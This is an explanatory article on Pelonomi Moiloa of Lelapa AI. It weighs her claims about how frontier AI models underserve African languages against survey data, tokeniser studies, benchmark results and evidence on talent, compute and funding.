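# Pelonomi Moiloa on the exclusion of African languages and communities from frontier AI

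## Who is Pelonomi Moiloa, and what does she say African users lose?

Pelonomi Moiloa is a South African engineer and the chief executive of Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company that builds transcription and translation software for African languages. Since 2023 she has argued in talks, essays and interviews that the AI systems now spreading around the world fail most Africans, and that people lose ordinary services such as medical care and banking as a result. She has a commercial stake in this argument because her company sells an alternative to the systems she criticises.

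According to Lelapa AI's *The Team*, Moiloa holds degrees in biomedical and electrical engineering from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. According to iAfrica, she took a master's in biomedical engineering from 2016 to 2019 at Tohoku University in Sendai, Japan, where she used neural networks to analyse images of neural activity. It reports that she then led a data science team at the South African bank Nedbank until the end of 2022, working partly on card fraud. Mzekandaba (2026) writes in *Lelapa AI eyes faster, ambitious growth* that she founded Lelapa AI in 2022 with Jade Abbott, Pravesh Ranchod, Vukosi Marivate, Benjamin Rosman and George Konidaris. The company's main product, Vulavula (Xitsonga for "to talk"), turns multilingual call-centre conversations into text that a bank or phone company can search. In 2023 *Time* magazine put Moiloa on its list of the 100 most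 influential people in AI, though she took the email about it for spam.

A few terms recur in her work and the debate around it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, built by one of a few large companies. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training models, however many people speak it. IsiZulu, the most common home language in South Africa, is an example. Moiloa prefers the term "majority world" for Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, where most people live. The "African language problem" is her name for the failure of digital technology to work in the languages most Africans speak.

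Moiloa argues that frontier models work badly in African languages, that this is already causing harm, and that Africans, not the big companies that build the models, are the right people to fix it.

Moiloa put the last of these bluntly in *Protecting machines from us*, a 2023 talk published by the Goethe-Institut, saying that worrying about sentient machines comes from "quite a privileged position" and that climate change "will get us first". She has since softened her criticism of the models' quality somewhat, telling Mzekandaba in September 2026 that they had improved on certain local languages for which developers have plenty of data.

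### The access argument

Moiloa gave her fullest account of the harm in May 2024, in a keynote at AI for Good, a summit held by the United Nations' telecommunications agency. The machine transcript in Digital Watch's *Organizing African talent to move humanity forward* (2024) garbles some words, but the steps of her argument are clear enough.

Moiloa begins with the distance many Africans live from the nearest clinic, school or bank, which some need days to reach. Most of those who use the internet do so by phone, often a basic handset rather than a smartphone, so a phone can bring them part of these services at a much lower cost. Her examples are advice to farmers on crops and weather, payment by mobile money, and clinic bookings that make sure a health worker is there when the patient arrives. But the common language of technology is English. Someone who speaks neither English nor another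 language that technology handles well, such as French or Portuguese, gets nothing from the service unless its developer could afford to add more languages. AI could add them cheaply, but current models leave out most of the continent's languages. Children also have to learn English before they can use the internet to learn maths.

A bank that answers its phones only in English shuts out an isiZulu speaker whether or not language models exist. Moiloa more or less acknowledges this when she blames institutions that "have decided to operate in singular languages". AI changes the cost of fixing the problem, so most of the loss she describes is a remedy people aren't getting, rather than new harm from frontier models. The models could cause new harm if companies replace multilingual staff with chatbots that only work well in English.

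The remedy has worked in at least one case. In 2025, Africanews reported on Kelebogile Mosime, who farms 21 hectares at Rustenburg and uses an app called AI-Farmer to ask in Setswana about insects and sick plants. She says the answers are useful. She is only one user, but she is getting what the keynote describes, which is expert advice by phone in the language the farmer thinks in.

The step about phones is less certain than it looks. In a March 2026 interview, *Why AI struggles with African languages* (Sulaiman, 2026), Moiloa guessed that only about 22% of people on the continent get online through a mobile device. If that is roughly right, even an online service in flawless Hausa would miss most of the people she has in mind. Ordinary voice calls reach more people, which is a reason to work on speech before chatbots.

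### Bills, lectures and a knock on the head

Moiloa told Sulaiman about her time in Japan to explain what the barrier feels like. Two weeks before her course began, the university told her it would be taught in Japanese, which she did not speak. She sat through lectures guessing at the content from the pictures. She couldn't read her gas and electricity bills, and had to find someone to interpret them before the supplier cut her off. After hitting her head in a skiing accident, she went to hospital and tried to describe what was wrong, but the staff X-rayed her neck.

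Her labmates had the opposite difficulty, since they could not read the English research papers that would have helped them. Moiloa could go home when she finished her degree, but she says most Africans face a language barrier permanently in their own countries, because institutions there work in a language inherited from a colonial power.

The hospital story is the strongest part of this, because a patient who can't say where it hurts may get the wrong treatment, while someone who misreads a bill loses money and an afternoon. But the comparison is misleading as a guide to how many people are in this position. Moiloa spoke no Japanese when she arrived in Sendai. Most South African schools teach in English from the fourth grade at the latest, so the typical South African dealing with an English-speaking bank knows at least some English. Surveys can measure how much English people know.

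### How many people can't use English?

Moiloa told Sulaiman that most people "actually don't speak the language" of their institutions. In South Africa, she said, about 8% of the population speaks English at home, so 90% must either learn a new language or get by with what little they know.

The 8% is right. DispatchLIVE's *Only 8% of South Africans speak English at home* (2019) cites 8.1% from the official household survey, and the 2022 census found 8.7%. But the language people speak at home is a poor measure of which languages they can speak. Eighty20's *Nearly 31-million South Africans are proficient in English speaking and comprehension*, a consultancy's analysis of a survey of 20,000 people, gives a more relevant figure. Pressportal's *Johann Koster Highlights Strategic Value Of MAPS® As MRF Releases Latest Consumer* (2025) reports that the 2024 round of the same survey represents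 43.6 million people aged 15 and over. The two figures may come from different years, but together they suggest that about 70% of South Africans in that age range can speak and understand English. Taken literally, her claim is wrong for South Africa.

"Speak and understand" is a low bar, since following a conversation in a shop is much easier than reading a loan agreement. Casale and Posel (2010), in *English language proficiency and earnings in a developing country*, used a 2008 national survey that asked people how well they read and write. Among black South Africans aged 25 to 65, only about 1% spoke English at home, but 35% said they could read and write it "very well". Home use therefore greatly understates ability, which weakens Moiloa's inference. Her conclusion still has some support, because almost two thirds of the group lacked the kind of English needed for a government form. People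 probably overstate their ability in surveys, too. Casale and Posel cite a study in which residents of poor areas of Cape Town overstated their English.

In the same data, about 58% of the group could read and write their home language very well, and 34% could do so in both that language and English. So roughly a quarter could do so in their home language but not in English, and they would gain most directly from translated text. Around 40% did not claim to read and write either language very well. Many of them no doubt read adequately, but a service that uses speech would probably help this group more than a translated website.

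Her claim holds up better across the continent, though only just. In *800 languages and counting*, Logan (2017) analysed interviews by Afrobarometer, an African survey network, and found that just 2% of people in 35 countries named English, French or Portuguese as their home language. In an earlier round covering 20 countries, 48% said they spoke at least one European language well, so a slim majority did not. Logan notes that some of the national figures are well above expert estimates.

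| Measure | Population | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English at home | South Africans, survey published 2019 | 8.1% | DispatchLIVE |
| Speaks and understands English | South Africans aged 15 and over | about 70% | Eighty20, Pressportal |
| Reads and writes English very well | Black South Africans aged 25–65, 2008 | 35% | Casale and Posel |
| English, French or Portuguese as home language | 35 African countries, 2011–13 | 2% | Logan |
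| Speaks a European language well | 20 African countries, 2008–09 | 48% | Logan |

Only 10% of Tanzanians said they spoke a non-African language well, the lowest share of the 20 countries, so an English-only service fails nearly everyone there. But 99% spoke Swahili well, though only 9% called it their home language. One good Swahili system could therefore serve almost the whole country, even though a count of home languages alone would suggest that Tanzania needs a hundred systems.

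The South African problem is still substantial. If 31 million of the 43.6 million people aged 15 and over can hold a conversation in English, more than 12 million cannot. They are disproportionately old. According to Eighty20, 81% of Generation Z can speak and understand English, compared with under half of Baby Boomers. Older people also have the most need for clinics and pension offices. But the age pattern suggests that this part of the problem will shrink even without AI.

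Many people who manage in English still manage better in another language. *Home language and English language ability in South Africa* (2011), which draws on the same 2008 survey, found that people typically report considerably higher ability in their home language. Casale and Posel estimated that black men in paid work who read and wrote English very well earned almost 55% more than otherwise similar men who did not, while skill in an African language brought no additional earnings. They warn that the estimate may be too high, since good English also tends to go with other advantages that employers pay for. Still, it fits the more careful version of Moiloa's argument. She told the BBC, in remarks carried by Africanews, that English is "the language of opportunity" and that "many South Africans who don't speak it" miss out on healthcare, banking and government support. She is right that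 many people are affected, and her argument does not depend on their being a majority.

### The $300 billion

Moiloa also told Sulaiman that "some studies" show that offering a product in local languages can raise a business's revenue by up to 40%, and that "we've kind of estimated" that $300 billion of revenue is "just sitting on the table".

She named no study for the 40% and gave no method for the $300 billion, which is her own side's estimate. It isn't clear which region the $300 billion covers, because she had just been talking about South America and South-East Asia as well as Africa. If it comes from applying the 40% to every business concerned, those businesses would need current revenue of about $750 billion. That calculation would also treat "up to 40%", a best case, as the typical result.

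Even a solid version of the figure would measure very little of what African users lose. If a phone company wins isiZulu-speaking customers from a rival by answering in isiZulu, its revenue rises, but total spending may not change. A patient who finally understands a diagnosis at a public clinic adds nothing to anyone's revenue. The figure makes sense as a pitch to companies, which are Lelapa's customers.

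### Twelve thousand homes

Moiloa also told Acumen, a South African business magazine, that "training a GPT-type model just once" uses as much electricity as 12,000 Johannesburg homes do in a month. Her 2023 talk shows where this figure comes from. In it, she said that training ChatGPT used "12,000 megawatts" and emitted more than 522 tons of carbon dioxide, and she assumed that a South African household uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month. Megawatts measure the rate of electricity use, so she must have meant megawatt-hours (MWh). At 1,000 kWh each, 12,000 homes use 12 million kWh, or 12,000 MWh.

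The claim's two figures are inconsistent. Dividing 522 tons by 12,000 MWh gives about 44 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, which would require an almost entirely nuclear or renewable supply. The likely source is a 2021 estimate by the computer scientist David Patterson and colleagues for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT. They estimated 552 tonnes and about 1,290 MWh, or a little over 400 grams per kWh, which was normal for the American grid at the time. Her emissions figure is therefore about right for GPT-3, but her energy figure is about nine times too high. The correct comparison would have been about 1,300 homes.

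Models have since grown so much that, for "a GPT-type model" in general, 12,000 homes is now more likely too low than too high. Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, took 30.84 million hours of computing on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21,600 MWh before cooling and other overheads, or enough for well over 20,000 of the homes in her comparison for a month. Most leading companies publish nothing comparable for their newest models, which may well have used more.

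Her use of the number is less convincing. She presents it as a choice between having a GPT model and powering the homes, and says "those are the types of trade-offs you're expecting people to make". Hardly anyone in Johannesburg faces that choice, because a company trains a model once, usually on another continent's grid, and then serves it to many people. Spread over 100 million users, 12,000 MWh is 0.12 kWh each, about what a 60-watt bulb uses in two hours. The trade-off would be real for a government that wanted to train its own frontier model on a grid that was short of power, as South Africa's was when she gave the talk. Her comparison is therefore relevant to how Africans should build models, but it doesn't show that using existing ones takes too much electricity.

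Acumen's article says in its own words, without citing a source, that big technology companies subsidize up to 90% of the cost of serving their customers. It then quotes Moiloa on the consequence, that two billion people in the majority world "won't be able to rely on this technology" for essential services. Her worry is broadly reasonable. If customers really pay only a tenth of the cost, ending the subsidy would multiply prices by ten, and the poorest users would drop out first.

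But prices have been falling much faster than that. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of using a model that performs as well as the one behind the original ChatGPT on a broad test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes and that users pay for. Subsidy can't explain most of this drop. Even if companies charged full cost in 2022 and only a tenth of it in 2024, the underlying cost would still have fallen about 28-fold. If that 90% subsidy ended, users content with the same quality would still pay far less than they did two years earlier.

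The test behind those prices is in English, which weakens this answer and supports Moiloa's case. A model that is now very cheap for an English speaker may still be bad at isiZulu. It may also split isiZulu words into more tokens, which would make the same question cost more. The two billion people she mentions are more likely to get a cheap service that works badly in their languages than to lose a good one because prices rise.

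## Why do leading models handle African languages poorly, and how large is the gap?

Leading models handle African languages poorly mainly because they have too little text to learn from. Language models train on huge quantities of writing, mostly from the web, which has very little in most African languages. Moiloa also blames the structure of African words and the way people mix languages when they talk. Word structure makes models slower and more expensive to use, but it seems to have little to do with how often they make mistakes.

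### Why there is so little text

Moiloa told Sulaiman that most African languages have an oral tradition, so there was less writing to begin with. Colonial governments then stopped people from speaking or recording their languages, she said, and much of what officials wrote down is in European archives that African states can't access. Relatively few Africans are online, so the web hasn't made up for this. She said, "we can't scrape the archives, we can't scrape the internet".

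Her claim that colonial rule made the languages illegal fits some colonies better than others. In Angola, a Portuguese decree of 1921 barred African languages from schools except for religious teaching, and allowed people to print them only next to a Portuguese translation. In South Africa, by contrast, missionaries printed isiXhosa and isiZulu newspapers in the nineteenth century, and the apartheid government required black primary schools to teach in African languages. But that government ran universities, courts and ministries in Afrikaans and English, so few people had a reason to write anything long or technical in isiZulu.

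The effect of state backing is still visible in which African languages models support. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025) found only four African languages that every multilingual model in its small-model group covered: Afrikaans, Amharic, Swahili and Malagasy. isiZulu was not among them, although the 2022 census found that more than twice as many South Africans spoke it at home as spoke Afrikaans. Each of the four had a state's support. Amharic was the language of government in Ethiopia, which Italy occupied for only five years. Malagasy was the written language of a nineteenth-century kingdom, and Tanzania made Swahili its national language after independence.

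Moiloa is probably right that language policy matters a great deal, but colonial governments don't deserve all the blame. Most African states kept English, French or Portuguese for official business after independence, so sixty years of laws, textbooks and court records were not written in local languages. Ife Adebara, a researcher whose work is described in African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026), blames both colonial and post-colonial policy. *Where Are We?* (2025), which tested leading models on Sahara, a set of African-language tasks, also traces the differences in their performance to policies that left some languages with little data.

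Opening the European archives would help historians more than model builders. Even a million pages of 300 words each, divided among 300 languages, would give each language a million words, or about ten long novels. New recordings look more promising. African Business reports that a team with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation released 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages in late 2025. If the grant covered the whole cost, that is about $240 an hour, and 500 hours in a new language would cost around $120,000. This is a small sum for companies that train frontier models, but they have had little commercial reason to spend it. The gap also tends to widen by itself, because people use a language more online when the tools for it work, and this produces more text for training the next model.

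### How a model cuts up "ngiyagijima"

Moiloa's favourite example, which she gave to Acumen, is "ngiyagijima", isiZulu for "I am running". The word has four parts: *ngi-* means "I", *-ya-* marks the present tense, *-gijim-* means "run", and *-a* is the verb's ending. "They are running" is *bayagijima*, and "I am not running" is *angigijimi*, which changes at both ends. IsiZulu is agglutinative, which means it joins many meaningful parts into one long word. A single verb can take so many forms that most are rare even in a large collection of text, whereas English sentences reuse separate words such as "I", "am" and "running".

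According to Moiloa, models made for English split sentences at the spaces, and so treat a whole isiZulu sentence as one word with one meaning. That is a fair description of many older systems, but current models also split words into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary that the developer builds before training. In the most common method, a program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new unit. It repeats this, forming longer and longer units, until the vocabulary has perhaps 200,000.

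The sample is mostly English and other well-resourced languages. "Running" is common enough to become a single token, but *-gijim-* usually isn't, so the model has to build the isiZulu word from fragments that are common in other languages. It might, for instance, cut the word into *ng-iya-gij-ima*, which splits both the part that means "I" and the part that means "run". Contrary to Moiloa's account, the model does break the word into smaller pieces, but they are the wrong ones, and it has few examples from which to learn what they mean together.

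Models can learn agglutinative languages and inconsistent spelling if they have enough text or recordings. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 80.0% on a broad knowledge test in Turkish, which Moiloa mentions as another agglutinative language, against 85.5% in English. She also points out that the two o's in "Pelonomi" stand for different sounds, because Europeans fitted the Roman alphabet to languages it didn't suit. English spelling is at least as inconsistent ("though", "tough", "through"), but speech software handles it because it is trained on so many recordings.

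### What the extra tokens cost

Moiloa told Acumen that Lelapa tells investors current models are too dumb for complex language environments and too expensive for difficult ones. The claim about expense is easy to check because users pay by the token.

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) ran about 1,000 professionally translated sentences per language through 11 tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. All 19 African languages needed more tokens per word than English on every tokeniser. On o200k, the tokeniser OpenAI used for GPT-5, the number of tokens per word ranged from 1.35 times the English figure for Hausa to 8.92 times for N'Ko, a West African script. The table also gives the average score of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model with the same tokeniser, on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths.

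| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English (o200k) | Same, on Google's Gemma 4 | GPT-4o average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.54 | 1.70 | 74.4% |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 1.51 | 69.1% |
| isiZulu | 2.26 | 2.59 | 63.2% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 2.47 | 59.3% |
| Akan/Twi | 1.57 | 1.64 | 41.6% |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 1.55 | 37.0% |

With the o200k tokenizer, 1,000 words take 1,218 tokens in English, 2,749 in isiZulu and 8,969 in Amharic. If a customer sends a bank's chatbot 1,000 words and it replies with another 1,000, the exchange costs about 1.5 cents in English, 3.4 cents in isiZulu and 11.2 cents in Amharic, at the study's prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A bank with a million such exchanges a month would pay about $183,000 a year in English, $412,000 in isiZulu and $1.35 million in Amharic.

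These figures overstate the penalty because an isiZulu word often carries more meaning than an English one. *Ngiyagijima*, for example, means "I am running." Somide concedes that counting by the word inflates the result for languages like isiZulu, but the cost estimates still use the same number of words for every language. If an isiZulu translation has a third fewer words than the English, the customer's 1,000 words become 667 and the exchange costs 2.3 cents, about 1.5 times as much as in English. An extra cent on a long conversation is unlikely to decide whether a bank offers a service in isiZulu. The Amharic figure is probably too high for the same reason, but no plausible correction would bring a ratio of 7.4 close to 1. The extra tokens also slow down the reply and reduce the amount of text that fits in the model's working memory.

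Comparing two tokenisers on the same language avoids the problem, since the number of words is the same for both. Amharic takes 8.97 tokens per word on o200k and 3.04 on Gemma 4, a cut of two thirds. Meta made a similar cut, from 11.9 tokens per word in Llama 3.1 to 3.7 in Llama 4. So most of the extra tokens for Amharic come from a developer's choice about what to put in the vocabulary. A bigger vocabulary doesn't help a language unless it includes pieces of that language's words. Gemma 4 has 262,000 units and barely reduces the token count for N'Ko, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 has 152,000 and needs about 30% fewer tokens for it.

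Nobody in the study has done the same for isiZulu, where Gemma 4 needs 16% more tokens than o200k. But for many users, the price of each token matters more than the number of tokens. If Gemma 4's Amharic is good enough for the job, the bank could run its Amharic service on that model for $49,500 a year at the study's prices, about a quarter of what the English service costs on GPT-5.

The last column of the table is evidence against word structure as the explanation for the errors. Wolof needs relatively few tokens, yet GPT-4o does very badly in it. IsiZulu needs many, and the model scores 26 points higher. Swahili, which is agglutinative like isiZulu, has the best score of all. Across the 15 languages with data, Somide found almost no correlation between token ratio and accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Fifteen languages are too few to rule out a modest effect, but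 the amount of training text looks like a much better explanation.

### Eight languages in one soap opera

Moiloa told Sulaiman that her team once analysed an episode of a prime-time South African soap opera and found eight languages in it. People in South Africa often switch languages between or within sentences, which linguists call code-switching. She says that typical models, even multilingual ones, can't detect the presence of more than one language, but that Lelapa's researchers have looked inside their own models and seen them register the change.

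This is plausible for speech. OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used transcription model from 2022, by default detects one language in the first 30 seconds of a recording and transcribes the rest as if it were in that language, so it would handle the soap opera badly. The claim is less convincing for text. A chatbot doesn't have to label a language to answer in it, and the web contains plenty of mixed writing. Finding a language signal inside Lelapa's models is also weak evidence about other developers' models. The accuracy tests that researchers usually cite pose each question in a single language, so they can't show whether she is right. If she is, they overstate how well the models would do on a real phone call in Johannesburg.

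### How much accuracy do users lose?

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at Lelapa AI, is one of the more careful comparisons. The researchers hired native speakers in 12 countries to write about 7,500 questions and answers in 15 African languages, each with an English version and a picture, on subjects such as local food and customs. Because the speakers wrote the questions themselves, the test avoids the American content of translated exams. For comparison, the researchers also ran two older text-only tests. AfriXNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and AfriMMLU tests general knowledge.

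Most of the models tested were small and open. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in 2025. The table shows how scores changed from English to the African languages.

| Test (score from guessing) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3n 4B | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI (33%) | 89.7% → 76.3% | 78.3% → 51.2% | 81.1% → 34.3% |
| AfriMMLU (25%) | 94.0% → 83.5% | 62.2% → 37.6% | 73.8% → 36.1% |
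| Afri-MCQA (25%) | 78.7% → 76.3% | 55.2% → 41.5% | 49.8% → 31.3% |

Gemini's accuracy on general knowledge drops from 94% in English to 83.5% in African languages, which means its error rate nearly triples, from 6% to 16.5%. On AfriXNLI the error rate more than doubles. The small Qwen model scores 81% on that test in English but does little better than guessing in African languages. This matters because small open models are the ones that a clinic or a start-up can afford to run on its own machines.

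On Afri-MCQA, language makes hardly any difference to Gemini's score, and it gets more than a fifth of the questions wrong even in English. It seems to lack some of the necessary cultural knowledge in any language. Having four answers to choose from also inflates its score. When Tonja and colleagues removed the options and asked it to write its own answer, its score in English fell to 38%. The gap between the models is even wider for speech. Gemini could nearly always identify which of the 15 languages it was hearing, while the Qwen models did about as well as chance.

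The averages hide large differences between languages. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) had three people per language rate 50 translations from English by each of three models on a scale of 1 to 5. In Hausa, GPT-4o Mini scored 4.46, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.19 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.37. In Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2.3 million speakers, Gemini scored 2.20 and the other two scored barely above 1. The sample is small, and the Fongbe raters were less confident readers of their language than the Hausa raters were of theirs, but differences between raters can't account for a gap of more than three points for two of the models.

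Counting sentences can make a language look much better supplied with translated text than it is. The researchers drew on 992,000 sentence pairs for Hausa and 915,000 for Fongbe, but when they checked a sample of 50 pairs, they found serious problems, especially in the Fongbe. Some of the supposed Fongbe was Chinese in Roman letters, and some was gibberish from a faulty file conversion.

All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released far stronger ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The scores therefore reflect the gap in 2025, which the new models may well have narrowed.

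There is good reason to expect that, because progress on isiZulu has been fast. *Comparing Africa-centric Models to OpenAI's GPT3.5*, a February 2023 paper by Abbott, Dossou and Mbuya for Lelapa, tested the model behind the first ChatGPT. On BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, GPT-3.5 scored roughly zero in both directions between isiZulu and English. M2M100, a multilingual translation model that doesn't specialise in African languages, scored 21.2 into isiZulu and 38.0 into English. GPT-3.5 turned a sentence about helping people at an institution into one about using up plant material, and a statement about Tanzania into one about South Africa. It did much better at picking out names and dates, scoring 87 against 91.5 for the best African-focused model.

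A year and a half later, GPT-4o answered 68% of AfriMMLU's isiZulu questions correctly. The tests are different, but a model that garbled simple sentences couldn't have scored that high. Moiloa's remark to Mzekandaba that models have improved on local languages with enough data therefore fits the evidence better than her investor pitch.

### The few and the rest

Hussen and colleagues' survey is the usual source for how many African languages the models leave out. The preprint counts 42 with some support, and African Business reports 41 for the published version. About 98% of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages therefore have no support.

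The number is a poor measure of frontier models' language coverage. Hussen and colleagues explain that the companies behind GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and most of the other large models in the survey don't clearly document which languages they support. The count comes mostly from older and smaller models, and a single translation system accounts for 38 of the languages. Listed support is also a weak guide to quality. That translation system's developers list Fongbe among its languages, and newer commercial models still fail at it.

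Counting languages also exaggerates how many people lack support in any language they know. The 15 languages in *Afri-MCQA* are less than 1% of Africa's total, but they have about 393 million speakers, counting people once for each of these languages they speak. Most of Africa's 2,000 languages have far fewer speakers than isiZulu or Hausa, and many of those speakers also know a larger language.

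*Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, describes leading models as strong in the most common African languages, such as Swahili and Yoruba, and patchy in others. Lelapa AI used the word "unevenly" in April 2026 to sum up results from AfroBench, a collection of tests in 64 African languages. Performance doesn't simply follow the number of speakers. Wolof is the main spoken language of Senegal, and Akan/Twi has about nine million speakers, mostly in Ghana, yet GPT-4o scored around 40% in both. Better data would help the most people in languages like these, whose millions of speakers still get much worse answers than Swahili speakers do.

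## Does it matter who builds the models?

Moiloa thinks it matters a great deal whether the better data Wolof speakers need comes from a lab in Dakar or from Google, though it isn't obvious why the speakers themselves should care. In her 2024 keynote she said big technology companies haven't solved the African language problem "because they're not the right people to do it, but we are". By "we" she meant the African research groups, volunteer communities and companies that work on language, including her own.

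Moiloa argues both that Africans will build models that work better for Africans and that Africans should own and profit from what they build. Researchers can test the first claim and have found limited support for it so far, but no benchmark measures ownership.

### Who leaves

In her 2023 talk, Moiloa complained that rich Western labs draw gifted Africans away from the problems of people at home. Leading labs do employ Africans, including Shakir Mohamed, a South African who has worked at Google DeepMind for years. Moiloa added that many who leave spend much of their energy fighting for recognition in their new institutions, and she borrowed the novelist Toni Morrison's point that racism distracts people from their work.

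The leading labs don't publish their researchers' countries of origin, so the nearest current figures come from conferences and papers. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sampled more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. Its key findings cover Europe, India, South Korea and Singapore, but not Africa. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) gives figures for language technology researchers. In two of its 15 topics, 2% of the sampled researchers worked at African institutions, and in the other 13 none did. Every percentage in the table is even, which suggests a sample of 50 per topic. If so, the African total is two people out of 750.

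These figures are based on where people work, so a Nigerian at Google in California counts as North American. They show how few such researchers African institutions employ, but not how many have left Africa. *Repatriating Talent*, an article about Lelapa's early days, cites an older figure that over 74% of foreign-born students who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed there, but that figure covers every nationality.

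Work abroad still attracts Africans. According to allAfrica's *Le Royaume-Uni accélère la chasse aux cerveaux dans le continent* (2026), Britain granted 126 Global Talent visas to Nigerians in the third quarter of 2025, more than to Germans or Italians, though these visas cover all fields, not only AI. Gibson's *Young Africans turn brain drain into brain gain* (2026) reports a survey in which young Africans still wanted to work abroad but increasingly saw it as temporary.

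Moiloa's argument is weaker when she assumes that people who leave stop working on problems at home. Mohamed helped found the Deep Learning Indaba, a large African machine learning gathering, while he worked at DeepMind. David Adelani, a Nigerian at McGill University in Montreal, led the team that wrote AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU. These examples include only people who continued such work, and nobody counts the engineers who now improve advertising systems. But a job abroad can also supply money and computers for work on African languages.

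Lelapa itself has trouble keeping staff. Moiloa told Sulaiman that it can't match salaries at Google or Apple. She said many engineers accept lower pay to work on something that helps their communities, but researchers are harder to keep because they want doctorates from famous universities. In May 2024 the company had 20 permanent staff across eight African countries.

### A year's wait for money already won

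Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of more than a thousand people who research African languages, many of them unpaid. Jade Abbott, Lelapa's technical chief, co-founded it. African Business credits it with translation tools for over 48 languages. In *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), Belay, Hussen and colleagues counted about 2,200 papers on African language technology published since 2005. They link the sharp growth after 2019 to grassroots groups like Masakhane and to new kinds of model that need less data for each language.

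Despite this record, Masakhane waited over a year for money that a well-known funder had already awarded it, Moiloa said in 2023. She said the funder also required an outside contractor to monitor the spending, "almost as if they're children". Some of this is ordinary caution about a young volunteer network, but a year is a long delay in AI. Abbott says in *Ecologies and Economics of Language AI in Practice* that raising funds for Masakhane was so painful that she and others started a company, which they thought would be faster.

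Payments can be a problem too. Moiloa said Barclays wanted to drop a machine learning summer school, probably the Indaba, as a customer because the school often sent money to African countries.

African start-ups have to look abroad for investors. Moiloa says most incorporate in other countries because venture capital firms won't otherwise invest, so intellectual property and much of the income leave the continent. Lelapa says big technology firms are the wrong builders, but one of its early backers was Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief. According to *Repatriating Talent*, Dean, Mozilla Ventures, the Africa-focused Atlantica Ventures and others together invested $2.5 million.

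### Chips and what they cost

In 2024 Moiloa said that Africa had only one commercial data centre with GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and that developers often waited for Americans to go to bed before renting computing time. Abbott puts the 2024 number at three. In March 2026 Moiloa still thought there was one, Amazon's in Cape Town, then recalled a possible second. She added that GPU clusters were "popping up" but not yet fully online. Cassava Technologies, an African network company, announced in 2025 that it would install Nvidia chips in South Africa and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

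"Only one" is out of date, but the shortage is real. *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns* (Whitehead, 2026) reports the African Development Bank's view in November 2026 that the continent was gaining little from the boom in AI and computing.

How much this matters depends on what a team wants to build. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model for all 11 of South Africa's official written languages, trained at the University of Cape Town on four GPUs in about 27 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting the same capacity would cost a little over $200. Teams also pay for failed attempts, as Abbott points out, but ten of them would add only about $2,000. Text was a much bigger constraint. The team had 2.5 billion tokens of Afrikaans but only 819,000 of isiNdebele.

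Moiloa puts the cost of training a frontier large language model at about $100 million, 40 times what Lelapa had raised from its early backers.

### "Build with us, not for us"

Moiloa's main argument against the big companies is about knowledge. In the keynote, as transcribed by Digital Watch, she said it is very difficult to build for people who aren't involved, because those people know what needs building and how to measure whether it works. She asked the audience to build with Africans, pay for computing power, and help communities generate, own and license their data.

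Involving speakers in building a model clearly helps. Abbott recalls that ChatGPT once counted in isiZulu as "Ku-one, Ku-two, Ku-three", which any speaker would have caught in seconds. A Fongbe reader would have spotted just as quickly the Chinese that Adjovi and colleagues found in supposedly Fongbe data. But a big company can hire speakers. Abbott says that the counting error has gone since Lelapa complained about it publicly, and that ChatGPT's isiZulu is now much better. Her example is therefore good evidence for "build with us", but it does little to show that OpenAI is the wrong builder.

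Abbott also argues that the number of people who speak a language, and how much money they have, decide whether anyone builds tools for it. This is true, including for Lelapa, whose eight languages are isiZulu, Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Sesotho, Afrikaans, West African French and South African English. In ITWeb Africa's *Africa's languages are becoming the next AI battleground*, Moiloa says they cover 520 million people, "almost half" the continent, though 520 million is closer to a third of Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people. These languages are sensible choices for a company that sells to call centres, but they don't help people who speak only Fongbe.

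### Why free models aren't enough

Meta, Google and Alibaba let anyone download some of their models, but Moiloa says "you cannot open source your way out of the problem". A free model still needs chips to run on, and developers who want to improve its isiZulu need isiZulu data.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this in *AfriqueLLM*. They trained open models further on about 25 billion tokens, mostly text in 20 African languages, with some maths, computer code and machine-translated text. The average score of Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B on seven African-language tests rose from 40.3 to 63.6, overtaking that of a Google model almost twice its size.

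Moiloa is right about data. Yu and colleagues tested a smaller model on five languages outside the original 20, including Wolof and Twi. Training on the other African languages left the average score at about 32. Adding text in those five raised it to 48.6.

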